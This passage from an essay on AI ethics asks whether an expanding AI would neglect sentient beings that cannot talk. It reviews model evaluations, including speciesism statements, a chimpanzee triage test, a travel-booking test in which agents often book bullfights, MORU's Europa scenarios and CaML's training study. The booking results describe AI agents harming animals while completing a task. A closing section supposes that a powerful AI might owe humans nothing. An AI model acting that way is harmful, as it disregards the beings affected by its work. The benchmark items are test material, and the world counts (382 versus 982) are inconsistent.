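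Moret's alternative, Sentientist CEV, would directly take into account the interests of all sentient beings, though he says that practical considerations might outweigh the reasons for adopting it. It would remove the species restriction, but an AI would still need a way to tell which beings are sentient. If the AI used conversation as the test, it would leave out the 382 worlds again.

### How language models treat animals

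Tests of current language models give some idea of the attitudes an expanding AI might pick up from human writing and from its training. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 statements expressing speciesism, which is discrimination based on species. One statement praised the softness of a pigskin jacket. On average, the models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist but judged only 34% morally wrong. They condemned using animals for fur more often than for meat (49% against 28%), which follows Western custom.

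A second experiment comes closer to the language criterion. A human and a chimpanzee are both dying, and there is only enough medicine for one. The description gives each a high or low cognitive capacity but the same capacity to suffer. People in an earlier study favoured the human in every such pairing. All seven models were indifferent when the two had equal cognitive capacity, and five of them favoured the chimpanzee when it had the higher capacity.

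The models therefore seem to give more weight to intelligence than to species. That favors intelligent aliens and may disadvantage any that suffer as much as we do but think much less. But the experiment concerned who should be saved from death, and many philosophers who count pain equally think death is a greater loss to a more complex mind. Jotautaitė and colleagues also warn that mentioning cognitive capacity may have led the models to weigh it, and they didn't vary whether the chimpanzee could use language.

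A model's actions may differ from its statements. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for customers who never mentioned animals. In one case, a customer wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the seven options include a bullfight and a flamenco show. Across thirteen such scenarios, choosing at random would avoid animal exploitation 65% of the time. No model did better. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the two worst did so 19% of the time.

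The harmful option was always written to fit the request best, so an agent that only tried to please the customer would pick it. Nobody has measured what human travel agents would book. When the instructions described the agent's employer as an ethical company that cares about animals, the share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The models could evidently take animals into account, but mostly didn't unless something in their instructions prompted them to.

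Brazilek and colleagues also found that models tended to avoid an activity more often when a larger share of the public discussion of it was about its effects on animals. With only thirteen activities, the link is uncertain, and it doesn't prove that the discussion caused the difference. But if models learn concern for animals from what people have written about animal suffering, they won't have learned any such concern for a creature nobody has met.

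*MORU*, a set of questions from Inspect Evals, does include aliens. It describes scenarios about organisms in the ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. In one, drilling faster would yield 50% more water samples but probably kill any organisms near the drill. In another, one scientist thinks the organisms' chemical signals might amount to pain, and a colleague says they are only chemical reactions.

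In a February 2026 run, five models scored between 0.78 and 0.87 out of 1 for considering the interests of beings that might have morally relevant experiences, but only 0.36 to 0.59 for taking precautions over unfamiliar beings. *MORU*, the makers' announcement, calls this one of several apparent blind spots the models share.

Other language models assigned these scores, which also cover questions about digital minds. Europa has no separate score. None of these studies compares an alien that can talk with one that can't, so they don't show whether a model would use speech to decide which one matters.

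Some evidence suggests that training can extend a model's concern to unfamiliar creatures. CaML, a group that tries to make models more compassionate, invented an animal called a Pardimulon and asked models about its suffering. The original model named Pardimulons as the main sufferers in 9 of 20 answers. A version with extra training on texts favourable to nonhumans did so in 19 of 20. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test was small, CaML evaluated its own training method, and mentioning an animal's suffering is easier than giving something up to prevent it.

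The AI company Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes the welfare of nonhuman moral patients among the values to weigh. According to Brazilek and colleagues, the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists risk to nonhuman welfare as a systemic risk, though it doesn't require developers to use any particular test for it. Such wording helps, but a model told to consider moral patients still has to decide which beings those are.

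### Could something prevent the neglect?

A civilization could treat conversation as sufficient for moral status but not necessary. Its settlers would still have to decide what to do with the 982 worlds where nobody conversed. If they settled those worlds by default, they would be treating conversation as a requirement in practice. To avoid that, they would need a second test or a different default.

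Science might eventually detect feeling directly and make language irrelevant, but such a detector would be hard to check. Researchers would presumably develop it on humans, who can report what they feel, and then have to trust it on bodies that work quite differently. It might also come late. If the settlers took ten of the 982 worlds a year and the detector arrived after 50 years, they would already have settled 500 worlds, of which about 195 would hold moral patients. Settlers who expected a detector would therefore have a good reason to go slowly, though they would have little reason to build one if they were satisfied with their language test.

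Speakers can also act for beings that lack language, as parents do for babies and campaigners do for hens. This has probably been such beings' best protection on Earth, and settlers could do the same elsewhere. But it depends on somebody noticing the creatures and suspecting that they suffer. People who believe that failing a language test proves a creature has no mind are less likely to look for signs of suffering.

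Protecting more beings also means giving up more. McClelland's worry about wasted precautions, which *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) shares, is more serious when whole planets are at stake. If a spared world could have been home to a billion people with good lives, sparing it needlessly is a large loss. The 1.6 in the worked example is only a threshold, so someone who thinks this loss is as bad as the harm of settlement would reject the second test. But settlers rarely have to choose between taking a whole planet and leaving it alone. They could protect a good deal while giving up much less, by building on the planet's moon or keeping away from breeding grounds.

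The last reply denies that there is any mistake. If moral status rests on reciprocity, so that we owe something only to those who can owe us something in return, then the 382 worlds hold no moral patients and the settlers wrong nobody. The worked example assumes otherwise, so it can't refute this view. But the view has the same difficulty with infants as contractualism does, and it may not protect humans from an expanding AI. A powerful enough AI might have nothing to gain from an agreement with us, and if obligations depend on mutual benefit, it would then owe us no more than the settlers owed the animals on those worlds. Humans can make and keep agreements, so we would still be protected if obligations depended only on that ability, but a reciprocity theorist would have to explain why it matters more than the ability to suffer.
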